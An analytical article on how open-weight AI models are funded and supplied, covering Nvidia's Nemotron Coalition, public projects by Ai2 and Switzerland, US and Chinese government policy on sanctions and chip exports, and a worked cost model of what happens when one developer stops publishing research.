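The Nemotron Coalition is the closest thing to a consortium so far. Lambert describes it as Nvidia's attempt to start one with its own money. Having a single funder avoids most of the bargaining among members, but it makes the project depend on Nvidia's priorities. In April he listed three reasons Nvidia might pull back: Nemotron could become good enough to compete with Nvidia's biggest customers, those customers could switch to their own chips and cut the profits that pay for Nemotron, or Nvidia could succeed so well that it decided to keep its best models for itself.

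Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, effective immediately, the company announced. Lambert thinks open models were one of Huang's personal bets and that their funding will very likely dry up while the company concentrates on delivering chips. Nvidia announced a new open model, Nemotron 4 Super, at the start of December (Martindale 2026, *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*). The announcement is weak evidence against Lambert's forecast, because Nvidia must have paid for most of the work before Huang left. Nvidia's commercial reason for supporting open models has not changed, so the budget for the next Nemotron will be a better test.

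Governments can pay for research that no company would find profitable. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia for fully open models and the computing to build them. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code, according to Mozilla.

| Project | Who pays | What it releases | Main weakness |
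|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert's proposed consortium | Ten to fifty companies | Near-frontier models | Members may disagree, and outsiders benefit for free |
| Nemotron Coalition | Mostly Nvidia | Weights and part of the data | Depends on one company's plans |
| Ai2's NSF project | The US government and Nvidia, about half each | Fully open models | Too small for the frontier |
| Swiss national model | Public funds | Weights, data and code | Too small for the frontier |

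Ai2's whole award, including $77 million from Nvidia, is only slightly more than MiniMax spent on development compute in one year. Public projects on this scale can't replace Kimi or Qwen, though fully open models are much more useful for research. A government that wanted an open model at the frontier would have to spend at least ten times as much.

### Governments and the supply of models

Chinese leaders publicly support open releases. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". It is hard to tell how much state money backs this support. Artzi sees an industrial policy at work, but thinks outsiders probably can't separate the Chinese laboratories' own resources from subsidies. State-owned China Mobile was one of Moonshot's investors in May, but one investment is little evidence about the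 whole industry. If state support is large, Chinese developers could keep releasing models at a loss for years. They would also be more exposed to a change of policy, for example if the government decided that China's best models were too valuable to give away.

The United States also came close to restricting the supply of open models. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that on 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation and said he was considering blacklisting Moonshot. Three days later, Huang published the open letter, which had 25 corporate signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not sign. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban on open models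 and decided against it by September.

Sanctions could still hurt developers that depend on American customers. According to Interconnected, Moonshot's new agreements with American hosts subject it to American law much more than before. When Moonshot gave its weights away, the US government had no payments to block. Royalties from American clouds could pay for the next Kimi model, but the US government could end them with a single decision.

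Limits on chips also affect the supply of open-weight models. In November, American officials moved to close a loophole that had let Chinese companies use advanced chips remotely in other countries. Martindale reports that rental prices for chips in Asia fell after the United States shut down smuggling routes to China. If enforcement holds, Chinese developers will have less compute for training models and serving customers. A shortage of compute for serving customers could push them towards releasing more weights, as it seems to have done for Moonshot.

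Lambert worries more about badly drafted laws in American states, followed by national ones. He expects criminals to eventually use a popular Chinese open-weight model in a major hack, and thinks Huang would have had the influence to prevent an overreaction.

### If one large developer stopped publishing

Suppose six developers each run a $10 million experiment every year, publish the result, and spend $1 million checking each of the other five results. Each developer gets six results for $15 million. If they all kept their results private, each would have to spend $60 million to get six results.

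| What the developers do | Cost of six results for each open developer |
|---|---|
| All six publish | $15 million |
| One stops, and the other five repeat its experiment once and share the result | $16.8 million |
| One stops, and each of the other five repeats its experiment alone | $24 million |
| All six stop | $60 million |

When one developer leaves, the others' costs therefore rise by 12% to 60%, depending on how well they coordinate. The developer that leaves still pays only $15 million, because it can still read what the other five publish. Each company has a reason to leave, because leaving raises its competitors' costs but not its own, even though all six would be much worse off if everyone left.

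Developers don't contribute equally. DeepSeek's reports have shaped the designs of several other companies, so the others would lose more if DeepSeek stopped publishing than if a follower did. If Alibaba stopped, it would mainly hurt the thousands of groups that train Qwen models further. Olmo 3's base model cost Ai2 about $13 million, and all of its post-training cost about $3.6 million. A team that had been getting its base model for free would not have to spend the full $13 million to replace it, since it could keep using an old Qwen model or switch to one from Nvidia, Amazon or Ai2. But its results would be worse than if Alibaba had kept releasing models, and the gap would grow as the old model aged.

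A revenue-sharing licence harms other developers much less than a closed model does. Zhipu can read Moonshot's technical report and use the same design in its own model without owing Moonshot anything, while a cloud company that sells K3 has to pay. If such licences bring in enough money, developers could keep publishing the research that saves the others the most. If they don't, developers may shorten their technical reports before they stop releasing weights, because the reports help competitors most and cutting them doesn't lose any customers.
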